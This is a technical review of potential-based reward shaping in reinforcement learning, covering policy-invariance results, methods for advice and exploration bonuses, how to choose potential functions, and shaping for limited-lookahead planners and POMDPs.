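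The symptom is therefore a trained agent that avoids the actions the designer recommended. Adding the potentials back also makes the advice useful early in training, because while all the learned values are still zero, the agent chooses by Φ alone and tries the detour first.

### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Simple advice can be hard to express even with action-dependent potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second and the agent takes it again, the undiscounted shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no extra reward for taking the action in the first state. The expert would rather state the extra reward directly and let the program find a potential that produces it.

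Let the expert's extra reward be A(s, a). The program needs a Φ for which γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) equals A(s, a), or, rearranged,

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s', a').

This has the form of the Bellman equation for a fixed policy with reward −A. The method therefore learns Φ as a second value function, using the negated advice as its reward, while the agent learns the main task. Since Φ changes during learning, the shaping reward uses its successive values. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent would have to add back only the initial potential, and nothing if Φ started at zero.

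The method was tested on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and a bonus for every move right or down. An agent that received the bonus directly got worse over time because it found a loop that repeatedly earned the bonus. The agent with the learned potential reached the goal and learned faster than an agent with neither.

In a second test, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps. The advice was a bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. In the last tenth of training, the agent averaged 9,982 steps with the learned potential, 9,511 with the bonus added directly and 5,115 with no advice. These figures use the best discount factor for each method, which was 0.4 for the learned potential and 0.8 for the agent without advice.

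Harutyunyan and colleagues also proved that, once Φ has converged for a fixed policy, the average shaping reward equals the expert's advice. This should have raised doubt about the guarantee, because the agent is then in effect maximising the original reward plus the advice, and arbitrary advice can change which policy is best.

Behboudian and colleagues found the error in the proof. At time t, the learned values differ from the original ones by the current potential Φₜ(s, a), which the agent has to add back. The initial potential is the right correction only for the first action, so starting Φ at zero does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

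The original tests used only good advice, so they could not show the effect of bad advice. Behboudian and colleagues used a 2 × 2 grid in which reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and the "expert" gave a reward of 1 for moves away from it. The 2015 method never converged to the optimal policy, even with more exploration, but the corrected version did.

However, the correction took away the method's benefit. When the expert instead rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Positive advice pushes Φ further below zero as learning continues. Suppose the shaping rewards have raised an advised action's value by 0.5, because Φ was about −0.5 when the agent received them. If Φ has since fallen to −1, adding Φ back leaves the action's value 0.5 below its true value, and the agent avoids the action.

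Behboudian and colleagues then proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the original reward and, separately, the total advice it can expect after each action. It chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξ × (expected advice),

where ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the agent acts on Q alone, so bad advice can delay it but cannot change what it is trying to maximise.

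PIES reached the optimal policy in the small grid whether the advice was good or bad. With good advice it also learned faster than an unadvised agent, slightly in the small grid and more clearly in the larger grid and the pole-balancing task. But Behboudian and colleagues matched the speed of the fade to the quality of the advice. In the small grid, the best settings removed bad advice after 5 episodes and good advice after 50. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is has to guess how quickly to fade it, and must leave enough training time afterwards for the agent to recover.

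### Paying back exploration bonuses

In tasks with rare rewards, designers often add a bonus reward for exploring, known as intrinsic motivation. The bonus might be larger for states the agent has seldom visited or for events it fails to predict. It depends on the agent's history and not just on the current transition, so the basic theorem does not cover it. It can also distract the agent. In one case, an agent rewarded for encountering unpredictable events kept watching a screen that showed random images.

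Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, pay the bonus as usual and take it all back at the end of the episode. If the episode has N steps, numbered from 0, and the bonus on step n is Fₙ, the final step receives

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_(N−2)/γ)

in place of its own bonus. The divisions make up for discounting. In a three-step episode with γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1 on the first two steps, the final step subtracts 1/0.81 + 1/0.9, or about 2.35. Seen from the start, the bonuses are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the repayment is worth 0.81 × 2.35, also 1.9, so the total is zero.

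At any point in the episode, later deductions will cancel the bonuses the agent has yet to receive. The only other deductions left are for bonuses it has already received, and its next action cannot change those. The proof therefore requires episodes that end and bonuses that do not depend on later actions. This excludes "empowerment" bonuses, which reward states according to what the agent could do from there.

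A large deduction on the last step can temporarily teach the agent that the end of an episode is bad, even if the goal is there. A centred version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each step's bonus before calculating the deduction, so that the expected shaping reward is about zero on every step, including the last.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) generalises the schedule for subtracting bonuses in a method called generalised reward matching. The program may subtract each bonus all at once or in parts, but not before the agent has received it, and the total subtracted must equal the bonus after adjusting for discounting. Subtracting the bonus immediately cancels it completely, and subtracting it at the end gives the earlier method. The paper proves that these schedules produce exactly the same shaping rewards as potentials that preserve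 the optimal policy.

Several schedules were tested in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps for a reward of 1. On its nth visit to a position in an episode, the agent received a bonus of α/n. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, an agent about to reach the goal loses 0.005 by waiting for one step but receives 0.0125 for a second visit to the same position, so it gains by waiting. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, it loses 0.01 by waiting and receives only 0.0025.

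The table gives the results for the first of these settings.

| Bonus scheme | Training steps to converge | Average episode length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Bonus never repaid | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | did not converge | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, centred | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, centred | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
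| Repaid after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| Repaid after 1 step, centred | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The agent with an ordinary bonus learned to reach the goal but took almost 25 steps longer than the agents with repayment after 10 steps. The agent with uncentred repayment at the end did no better than an agent with no bonus, despite the guarantee. Forbes and colleagues suggest that a long delay encourages the agent to keep exploring but can mislead it, while a short delay lets it learn sooner that the bonuses are worth nothing overall. In the second setting, where the agent gained nothing by dawdling, all the methods that converged ended within about two steps of each other, and an ordinary bonus led to faster learning than centred repayment at the end.

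In a separate test by Forbes and colleagues, an agent had to walk along a cliff to a goal, with a bonus from random network distillation (RND). RND trains one neural network to imitate another with fixed random weights, and rewards the agent where the imitation is poor, which tends to be in unfamiliar states. The agent never reached the goal with the plain bonus or with uncentred repayment. With centred repayment, it did as well as an agent without a bonus. On a cliff path 50 cells long, centred repayment gave significantly better returns than no bonus, but none of the agents learned a stable policy.

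### Correcting only the harmful bonuses

Delayed repayment has a serious weakness in long episodes because the final deduction can become very large. In DoorKey, with γ = 0.995, a bonus of 1 on the first of 640 steps becomes a deduction of about 25 at the end. Episodes of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, can last 4,500 steps. With γ = 0.99, the same bonus becomes a deduction of more than 10¹⁹.

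In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed deductions of this size when they tried repayment at the end. The agents almost immediately settled on standing still and never scored a point. Repayment after one step did better, but still significantly worse than a plain RND bonus. They also tried PIES, set to remove the bonus by the halfway point of training. The agent did well at first, but its performance declined quickly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

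ADOPS allows the bonuses to add up to different totals for different actions. It changes a bonus only if the bonus would make a bad action look good or a good action look bad. To check this, the agent keeps separate estimates of the value it expects from the game and from bonuses. If an action's game value is below the current policy's average, its combined value must also be below average. Any other action must have a combined value at least equal to the average.

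Suppose the current policy is worth 10 from the game and 4 from bonuses, or 14 in all. An action is worth only 9 from the game, plus a bonus of 6 now and 3 in later bonuses, for a total of 18. ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus to just under 2, which brings the total to just under 14. If the immediate bonus had been 1, the total would have been 13, and ADOPS would not have changed it.

This works in tasks that never end and with bonuses that depend on later actions, but the proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm does not settle on a policy when changing a single action would give a clearly better one. Accurate estimates are hard to get in a game where the agent may go a long time without scoring, and the estimates are worst early in training. One variant therefore starts with the plain bonus and phases in the corrections.

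In Montezuma's Revenge, all three versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the plain bonus and were significantly better than PIES and the repayment methods. The phased-in version was the best, and its advantage over the plain bonus was statistically significant (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each). This is fairly weak evidence of an improvement over the plain bonus, because it comes from one game and Forbes and colleagues tried several versions. The evidence that repayment fails in long episodes is stronger, because the size of the final deduction follows directly from the formula.

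### Several agents

When several agents act together, the best action for one depends on what the others do, so there may be no single optimal policy to preserve. Potential-based shaping instead preserves the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. According to Grześ, Lu and colleagues proved that this holds even if each agent has its own private potential.

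A coordination game that Grześ discusses shows what can still change. Agent 1 chooses between a safe path, which gives both agents a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky path, each agent picks a or b, and both receive 10 if their choices match or lose 10 if they differ. In one equilibrium, agent 1 takes the risky path and the agents' choices match. In another, agent 1 takes the safe path, for example because agent 2 would pick at random, making the average reward on the risky path 0.

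A potential of 5 on the risky path encourages the agents to try it during learning, which gives them more chances to learn to match. The same potential on the safe path makes them more likely to settle for 9. The guarantee holds in both cases because both outcomes were equilibria before shaping. Devlin and Kudenko point out that shaping can permanently change which joint policy a group learns, whereas a single agent under the usual conditions would still find its optimal policy. A designer working with several agents therefore has to compare the equilibria the agents reach with and without shaping.

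The zero-potential rule applies here too. If the game ends after the agents' choices and the mismatched ending has a potential of 25, the shaped reward for a mismatch is −10 + 25 = 15 without discounting. Mismatched choices then become a new equilibrium, in which both agents lose 10 under the original rewards.

### Several objectives

A designer may also keep objectives such as speed and safety separate, so that the reward is a list of numbers instead of one combined number. The useful policies are then those on the Pareto front, where no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) proves that potential-based shaping does not change which policies lie on this front, for one agent or several. For a single agent, this holds for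 the same reason as with one objective. From a given starting state, shaping changes each objective's return by an amount that does not depend on the policy.

The designer still has to pick one policy from the front, and shaping can affect that choice. Suppose one policy scores 10 for speed and 2 for safety, and another scores 6 and 5. A designer who picks the policy with the higher minimum score chooses the second, whose minimum is 5 rather than 2. If the starting state has a potential of 5 for speed and 0 for safety, the shaped scores are 5 and 2 for the first policy and 1 and 5 for the second. Both are still on the front, but the same rule now picks the first, so the designer should apply the rule to the original scores.

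## Choosing a potential function

Potentials differ in how much planning or experience they save. The guarantee that shaping preserves optimal behaviour doesn't help a designer choose among them, because it holds even for a potential that is zero everywhere and has no effect.

### The ideal potential

In principle, the best potential function is the optimal value function, Φ = V∗. Shaping lowers the value of each state by its potential, so every state then has an optimal value of zero. An optimal action has an expected shaped reward of zero, and every other action has a negative one. At the gap, V∗ is 7.55 at A and 9 at B. The detour earns −1 + 0.95 × 9 − 7.55 = 0, while the jump earns 7.0 − 7.55 = −0.55 on average. The better action can therefore be found by comparing expected next rewards, without looking further ahead.

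A designer who knew V∗ would not need a planner. The practical conclusion in Klassen's lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* is to use an estimate of V∗. Some errors in the estimate matter less than others. If Φ(s) = V∗(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the error, the expected shaped reward for action a is

Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) e(s') − e(s).

The last term is the same for every action in s, so a planner that looks one step ahead chooses a suboptimal action only if the errors differ between the states its actions lead to, and by enough to outweigh the difference in Q∗. At the gap, jumping always ends the trip, and the error is zero once the trip ends, so only the error at B affects the choice. The planner takes the detour as long as Φ(B) is above 8.42.

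### A first guess that experience corrects

Using a fixed potential is equivalent to starting with higher estimates, and the proof is short. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents that go through the same experiences. The first receives shaping rewards and starts with estimates Q₀(s, a). The second receives no shaping rewards and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). The proof shows that the second agent's estimates always stay exactly Φ(s) above the first agent's.

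The proof is by induction. The claim is true at the start. Suppose it is true at some later point, and both agents then take action a in state s, receive r and arrive in s'. The first agent changes its estimate in proportion to

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max over a' of Q(s', a') − Q(s, a).

The second agent's estimates are higher by Φ(s') in s' and by Φ(s) in s, so its change is in proportion to

r + γ max over a' of [Q(s', a') + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

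The two expressions are equal, so the claim is still true after the step. Within each state, the second agent's estimates are all higher by the same amount, which does not change how most common rules choose actions. One such rule is ε-greedy, which usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

A potential is a first guess at the values, and experience gradually replaces it. If the value estimates fit in a table, Wiewiora recommends using the potentials as their initial values and leaving the rewards unchanged. Shaping rewards are more useful when a neural network produces the estimates, because it is hard to set a network's initial output for each state.

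The equivalence also means that a potential can cause the exponential search times that Koenig found for pessimistic starting values. If the potential underrates the states on the way to the goal, the agent may abandon that route before ever reaching the goal.

### Why a constant shift matters

Adding the same constant to every state's potential doesn't change the ranking of the states, but it raises or lowers all the starting estimates. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that this can determine whether shaping works. They gave a Q-learning agent V∗ itself as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid. When all its estimates started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. It learned quickly when they started at zero, and its performance settled even sooner when they started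 slightly below zero.

If every estimate starts at Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate when its shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and lowers it when the reward is below that value. An agent that favours actions with high estimates will repeat the actions whose estimates rise and abandon the others. Steps to a higher potential should therefore receive a shaped reward above (1 − γ)Q₀, and steps to a lower potential should receive less.

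Suppose γ = 0.95, all estimates start at zero, and the only reward is at the goal. The agent is in a state with potential 0.50. A step forward leads to a state with potential 0.52, and a step back leads to one with potential 0.48. With no shift, the shaping reward for the step forward is 0.95 × 0.52 − 0.50 = −0.006.

| Constant added to Φ | Step forward | Stay | Step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.006 | −0.025 | −0.044 |
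| −0.5 | 0.019 | 0 | −0.019 |
| −1 | 0.044 | 0.025 | 0.006 |

The step forward is worth 0.038 more than the step back in every row. But in the first row the step forward is negative, so an agent that tries it then turns to untried actions, whose estimates are still zero. In the last row the step back is positive, so an agent that tries it first may keep repeating it. Only the middle row has the right signs, with the step forward positive and the step back negative.

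Adding a constant of −0.5 to the potential works in this state but not in every state. In a state with a potential of 0.90, which the constant lowers to 0.40, a forward step that raises the potential by 0.02 would receive a shaping reward of 0.95 × 0.42 − 0.40 = −0.001. When potentials are positive, discounting penalises every improvement smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential. To avoid this, Müller and Kudenko make the potential grow exponentially, for example by replacing Φ with 32^Φ. An improvement of 0.02 in Φ then multiplies the new potential by 1.07, which outweighs the discount factor of 0.95 in every state.

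They use the constant for a different purpose, to cancel the effects of the starting estimates and of any reward r that arrives on every ordinary step. The constant is

r/(1 − γ) − Q₀.

By Wiewiora's equivalence, the agent then behaves as if its estimates had started at Φ(s) + r/(1 − γ), which is the potential plus the value of receiving r forever. One experiment tested starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1 in a grid with a reward only at the goal. For each, only the matching constant led to the optimal route within 250,000 steps.

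The method was less reliable when every step gave a reward of −1. At γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 0, the constant is −20. End states must keep a potential of zero, so any ending, including a cut-off after 250 steps, immediately gives an extra reward of 20. In some runs, the agent learned to return to wherever an earlier episode had been cut off, and never found the goal. This did not happen in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The potential there was the car's speed, and the agent did best when the constant cancelled the −1 per step.

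The reward for reaching the goal also limits how large the potential should be. If the value estimates start at zero and the goal reward is 1, the shaped reward for the last step is 1 − Φ(s). A potential above 1 next to the goal makes this reward negative, so reaching the goal looks worse than taking an untried action.

### Distances and subgoals

Ng, Harada and Russell tested their potentials on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Every step earned −1, with no discounting. Away from the edges, the random moves cancel out on average, so the agent makes about 0.8 cells of progress per step. This suggests the potential

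Φ₀(s) = −(horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal)/0.8.

On a 10 × 10 grid, the start is 18 cells from the goal and has a potential Φ₀ of −22.5. The experiments also used Φ₀ at half strength. With Φ₀, a step towards the goal earns −1 + 1.25 = 0.25 and a step away earns −2.25. At half strength, the rewards are −0.375 and −1.625, so a step towards the goal is still better by 1.25. Both potentials sped up learning, although the half-strength one is wrong by half almost everywhere. It corresponds to optimistic starting estimates, about halfway between zero and the true values.

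A second grid had four numbered flags that the agent had to collect in order before going to the goal. If t is the estimated length of the whole trip and n is the number of flags collected, the potential was

Φ₀(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5.

This potential treats the five legs as equally long and places the agent halfway along the current one. With t = 40, it rises from −36 to −28 at the first flag and by 8 at each later flag. It gives no guidance between flags, but it still helped. A second potential with more careful estimates of the leg lengths also helped.

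A potential based on straight-line distance to the goal penalises an agent for walking around a wall, because the detour first takes it further from the goal. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* cites maze experiments by Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt in which rewards based on the shortest path worked better than those based on simple distance.

### Using search to compute distances

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban*, Yang, Preuss and Plaat (2021) used A∗, a standard shortest-path algorithm, to count the steps left to a solution, and set the potential to the negative of that count. A neural network then learned to play from images of the board.

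The network learned to solve 100 one-box puzzles within 60,000 steps without shaping, and about four times faster with it. With shaping, it also learned to solve 100 two-box and 60 three-box puzzles within 50,000 steps, but without shaping it solved only about 20% of them. The shortest solutions to these puzzles averaged 12.1 and 11.6 steps, respectively. The network was tested on the same puzzles it had trained on, so the results measure how fast it learned them, not whether it could solve new ones.

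The shaping rewards were not strictly potential-based, because they left out the discount factor (training used γ = 0.99) and penalised actions that made a puzzle unsolvable. The penalty was one more than the number of steps that had remained, so ruining a puzzle 12 steps from its solution gave a penalty of 13. Some of the improvement may come from this penalty, which gives the network a direct signal about dead ends. The method also needs A∗ to solve each puzzle first, and Yang and colleagues note that this takes too long on harder ones.

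A designer can reduce the computation needed by solving a simplified problem. For a robot in a large building, the designer could treat each room as one state, calculate each room's value, and use those values as potentials for the full floor plan. The robot gets extra reward when it goes through the right door, but has to find the door itself. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) applies shaping from simplified problems to Atari games. With this shaping, simple fully connected networks did as well as, or better than, the convolutional networks that researchers normally use for images.

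### Heuristics from classical planners

Planning programs for puzzles and logistics estimate the distance to a goal. Two common estimates, h_add and h_FF, are based on an easier version of the problem in which actions never undo earlier progress. A program can derive them from the formal description of the task, without expert advice. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (Gehring, Asai and colleagues, 2021) turns them into potentials.

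Gehring and colleagues use the potential −(1 − γ^h(s))/(1 − γ) instead of the more obvious −h(s), because planning heuristics estimate the number of steps to the goal without discounting, while the learning agent discounts future rewards. If every step earns −1, the formula gives the discounted value of a state h(s) steps from the goal. At γ = 0.99 and h(s) = 100, this value is −63.4, so a potential of −100 would be far off even if the heuristic were perfect. The formula also keeps the potential finite at dead ends, where h(s) can be infinite. At γ = 0.99, their potential is −100.

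They trained networks on small problems from eight planning domains, 20 times per domain, for 50,000 steps each time. They then used the learned values to guide greedy best-first search on larger problems. This search always expands the state that looks closest to the goal, and it could evaluate up to 100,000 states per problem. The table shows how many of 250 test problems it solved in three of the domains.

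| Guide for the search | Blocks | Ferry | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned without shaping | 73.1 | 40.4 | 0 |
| h_add alone | 126 | 138 | 106 |
| Learned with h_add as potential | 186.6 | 233.9 | 54.1 |
| h_FF alone | 87 | 250 | 243 |
| Learned with h_FF as potential | 104 | 250 | 79.8 |

Shaping helped the network learn in all three domains. In logistics, however, the search did much worse with the learned values than with the original heuristic. The agent reached about 500 goals during training with either heuristic, compared with 93 without shaping, so a failure to find goals doesn't explain the result. A good potential can lead an agent to the goal often and still not produce good estimates for larger problems. A designer who already has a strong heuristic should test it alone before training anything on top of it.

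### Asking a vision-language model

Where nobody can write down a distance, a model that understands images may be able to judge progress. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, showed such a model pairs of images from a simulated robot's camera and asked which was closer to a goal such as an open window. A second network learned to give each image a score x, so that the preferred image in a pair tended to score higher. The potential is

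Φ(s) = 0.9/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

or zero at the end of an episode. The factor 0.9 keeps it below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

The experiments used small models that run on a single graphics card, and the models' judgements were often wrong. Accuracy ranged from 47.7% for opening a drawer to 75.3% for opening a microwave, while always choosing the same side would score 49.5%. One model chose the second image in more than 80% of comparisons. The order of the images was random, so much of this bias cancels out in the scores.

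Shaping still sped up learning in all five tasks where accuracy was better than chance. In button-press, shaping with 59.4% accuracy led to faster learning than a detailed reward written by people. Adding the learned score directly to the reward, with no potential, interfered with learning in three of the five tasks. In the two tasks where accuracy was near chance, potential-based shaping helped slightly. Most of these comparisons rest on five training runs each, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the size of the differences between them.

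### Credit for steps in a proof

A potential can also guide reward design without being part of the reward. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) train language models to write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. They define the ideal potential of an unfinished proof as the probability that the model will complete it correctly. If three steps remain and each has an 80% chance of being valid, the potential is 0.51. It rises to 0.64, 0.8 and 1 as the steps succeed, and falls to zero at the first error.

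Nobody knows these probabilities, so training uses fixed scores. Every step of a correct proof scores 1. In a failed proof, steps before the first error score −0.05 and the rest score −0.1. Kim and Yun call the potential a "normative model" and do not claim that their rewards preserve the optimal policy. The fixed scores also differ from the potential, since the valid opening steps of a failed proof raise the potential but still receive a negative score.

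One of their models proved 56.7% of the problems in the MiniF2F benchmark within 64 attempts before this training, 59.2% after it, and 57.9% after training on the final result alone. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, it proved about 19% within 64 attempts in all three cases. The scores do not separate useful steps from valid steps that make no progress toward a proof. In one failed proof, the model substituted nine pairs of numbers into an equation, which Lean accepted, and then called an automatic procedure that could not handle the problem. Only that last call counted as an error.

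### How much experience shaping can save

The experiments show that good potentials help, but not how much learning time a designer can expect to save. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes an early answer by Laud and DeJong, who measured the number of decisions between an action and a reward that shows whether the action was good. If shaping makes this number small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region rather than the size of the whole state space.

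In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) prove a more detailed result for an agent that explores systematically. The designer supplies a guess Ṽ(s) at the value of each state and a factor β such that the true value is never more than βṼ(s). Suppose a state is worth 0.9, and one of its actions earns no reward and leads to a state whose guessed value is 0.4. If β = 1.5, that action is worth at most 0.6, so the agent soon stops choosing it and never has to explore the states reachable only through it. If β = 3, the limit is 1.2, which is too high to rule the action out.

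The result bounds the regret, which is the total return the agent loses while learning. For long training runs, the main term grows in proportion to

H β Ṽ_max √(nT),

where H is the length of an episode, Ṽ_max is the highest guess, n is the number of states left after ruling out the others, and T is the number of episodes. Ruling out 99% of the states therefore divides this term by ten. A standard bound without the guess has H² in place of H β Ṽ_max. With episodes of 100 steps, guesses of at most 1 and β = 1.5, that factor falls from 10,000 to 150.

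The proof assumes that the agent knows the reward function, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that no state can occur at two different times in an episode. The agent uses the guess Ṽ to cap its value estimates at βṼ(s) and to scale its exploration bonuses, rather than adding differences in potential to the reward as in ordinary shaping. The result therefore shows how much a good guess can help an agent that uses it in these ways, but doesn't establish a benefit from potential-based shaping.

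In simulated mazes, the cap helped more than the scaled bonuses. The benefit was large when the agent started in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, because it could ignore the other half, but much smaller when the agent started at the far end and had to walk the whole corridor anyway.

### What a misleading potential costs

A bad potential slows learning. For example, suppose an agent can finish for a reward of 1 or wait where it is for no reward, with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1. If the state has a potential of 10, both actions in effect start with an estimate of 10. The estimate for finishing falls quickly towards 1, but the target for waiting is 0.99 times its current estimate, so each wait lowers that estimate by only 0.1%. The agent waits for about 2,300 steps before it prefers to finish. Each tenfold increase in the potential adds about 2,300 more, so the delay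 is about 4,600 steps for a potential of 100 and 6,900 for 1,000.

Müller and Kudenko measured the effect of wrong guidance on a robot learning to open a door. They replaced the vision-language model with a program that knew the right answers and gave wrong ones at a chosen rate, and ran each setting 20 times. The robot learned faster with shaping than without it when at least 60% of the answers were right. When fewer than half were right, it tended to do worse at first. Even when every answer was wrong, it eventually learned to open the door and overtook the robot without shaping, perhaps because the misdirected rewards still made it explore more.

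## Reward design for planners with limited search

A learning agent can recover from a misleading potential because experience corrects its estimates, but a planner with a fixed potential and search depth repeats the same mistake whenever it returns to the same state. The invariance theorem does not rule this out because it guarantees only that shaping preserves the optimal policy. When a planner stops searching too early to find that policy, shaping can make the policy it chooses better or worse.

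### Shaping as leaf evaluation

Suppose a planner looks H steps ahead from state s₀ and its search stops in state s_H. The shaping rewards cancel as before, except at the two ends, so the shaped return of the plan is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_(H−1) + γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀).

The term in Φ(s_H), which vanished in the invariance proof, remains here because the search stops before the task ends. Every plan starts in s₀, so subtracting Φ(s₀) affects them all equally. The planner therefore ranks its plans as if it had kept the original rewards and used Φ as a leaf evaluation.

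Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, prove this identity. It also works in reverse, so a designer can rewrite any leaf evaluation as potential-based shaping. They caution that equal rankings do not guarantee equal behaviour in every approximate planner, but they do in the planners they study, including UCT. In UCT, shaping lowers every return sampled from a node by that node's potential, which leaves the differences in value between its actions unchanged. A search that normalises values across the whole tree, as MuZero does, could behave differently, because shaping shifts the values at different nodes by different amounts.

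The leaf term can matter a lot, for example in a corridor where the goal is six steps to the left of the start and the only reward is at the goal. The planner looks three steps ahead without discounting. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, so it is −6 at the start.

| Three-step plan | Distance left at the end | No shaping | With shaping | With shaping, but zero potential at the horizon |
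|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps left | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Two left, one right | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| One left, two right | 7 | 0 | −1 | 6 |
| Three steps right | 9 | 0 | −3 | 6 |

Without shaping, all plans tie, so the planner has no basis for choosing a direction. Shaping gives going left a score of +3 and going right a score of −3. The planner takes a step left, plans again from there and reaches the goal in six moves.

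The last column shows the scores if a programmer sets the potential to zero at the search horizon, as the rule requires for end states. Every plan then scores 0 − (−6) = 6, so the plans tie again. The potential needs to be zero only in states where the task itself ends.

A poor potential can trap the same planner. Suppose the robot is in an alcove, with a wall between it and the goal, and has to move five steps away from the goal before it can go around the wall. If the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, every three-step plan that leaves the alcove ends further from the goal than it started. The robot therefore never leaves, even though leaving is still optimal under the shaped reward. Five steps of lookahead might not be enough either, because the search has to reach a state with a higher potential than the alcove.

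With discounting, deeper search also reduces the effect of errors in the potential. If Φ is wrong by ε at the end of an H-step plan, the plan's score is wrong by γᴴε. At γ = 0.95, ten steps of lookahead reduce the error by about 40%.

### The same sum in shortest-path search

Dijkstra's algorithm finds a shortest route by expanding places in order of their distance from the start. A∗ expands them in order of that distance plus h, an estimate of the distance still to go. The two algorithms are closely related because of the same cancelling sum.

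Let c(u, v) be the cost of the edge from u to v, and replace it with

c'(u, v) = c(u, v) + h(v) − h(u).

Along any route from the start s to a place v, the intermediate estimates cancel. If g(v) is the original cost of the route, the new cost is

g(v) + h(v) − h(s).

Since h(s) is the same for every route, Dijkstra's algorithm on the new costs expands places in order of g + h, as A∗ does on the original costs, if both break ties the same way. The new costs are potential-based shaping with Φ = −h and γ = 1, because a reward is minus a cost.

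Dijkstra's algorithm requires nonnegative edge costs. The new costs meet this condition if h(u) ≤ c(u, v) + h(v) for every edge, which is the definition of a consistent heuristic. If the estimate drops by 5 along an edge of cost 1, the condition fails because the new cost of that edge is −4.

In the corridor, every step costs 1 and h is the distance to the goal. From the start, a step left has a new cost of 1 + 5 − 6 = 0, and a step right 1 + 7 − 6 = 2. Dijkstra's algorithm on the original costs expands five cells on each side of the start before it reaches the goal. On the new costs, it can reach the goal without expanding any cell on the right.

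A∗ searches until it has found a best route, so a consistent heuristic changes only how much it searches. The three-step planner has to act before its search reaches the goal, so the same heuristic also changes which action it takes.

### Planning when the state is uncertain

A robot often has to act without knowing its exact state. The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives only incomplete information about the state. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every action and observation. A POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, so a designer can assign a potential Φ(b) to each belief b and use the shaping reward γΦ(b') − Φ(b), where b' is the updated belief.

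In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013) applied this form of shaping to planners that search a few steps ahead between actions. They describe two main kinds of potential. One averages the potentials of the possible states, weighted by probability. The other measures how certain the belief is, for example by its negative entropy, which is −0.69 for a 50/50 belief and −0.33 for a 90/10 belief.

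If the agent observes without moving, its possible new beliefs average out to its old one, so the expected value of the first kind of potential stays the same. The expected value of the second kind rises, so a short search can give the agent credit for observing even when the benefit lies beyond the search horizon.

Eck and colleagues tested shaping on RockSample, where an agent in a grid earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one and earns 10 for leaving. It can check rocks from a distance before deciding whether to sample them. Without shaping, a planner with a short horizon took the certain 10 for leaving whenever it could, even when it could have sampled rocks first.

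The experiments tested three potentials: one for certainty about the rocks, one for being close to a rock of uncertain quality, and one that put learning about the rocks before leaving. All three improved the original return at the shortest horizons, and none made it significantly worse at any horizon. The third did much better than the others because it corrected the specific mistake the planner was making.

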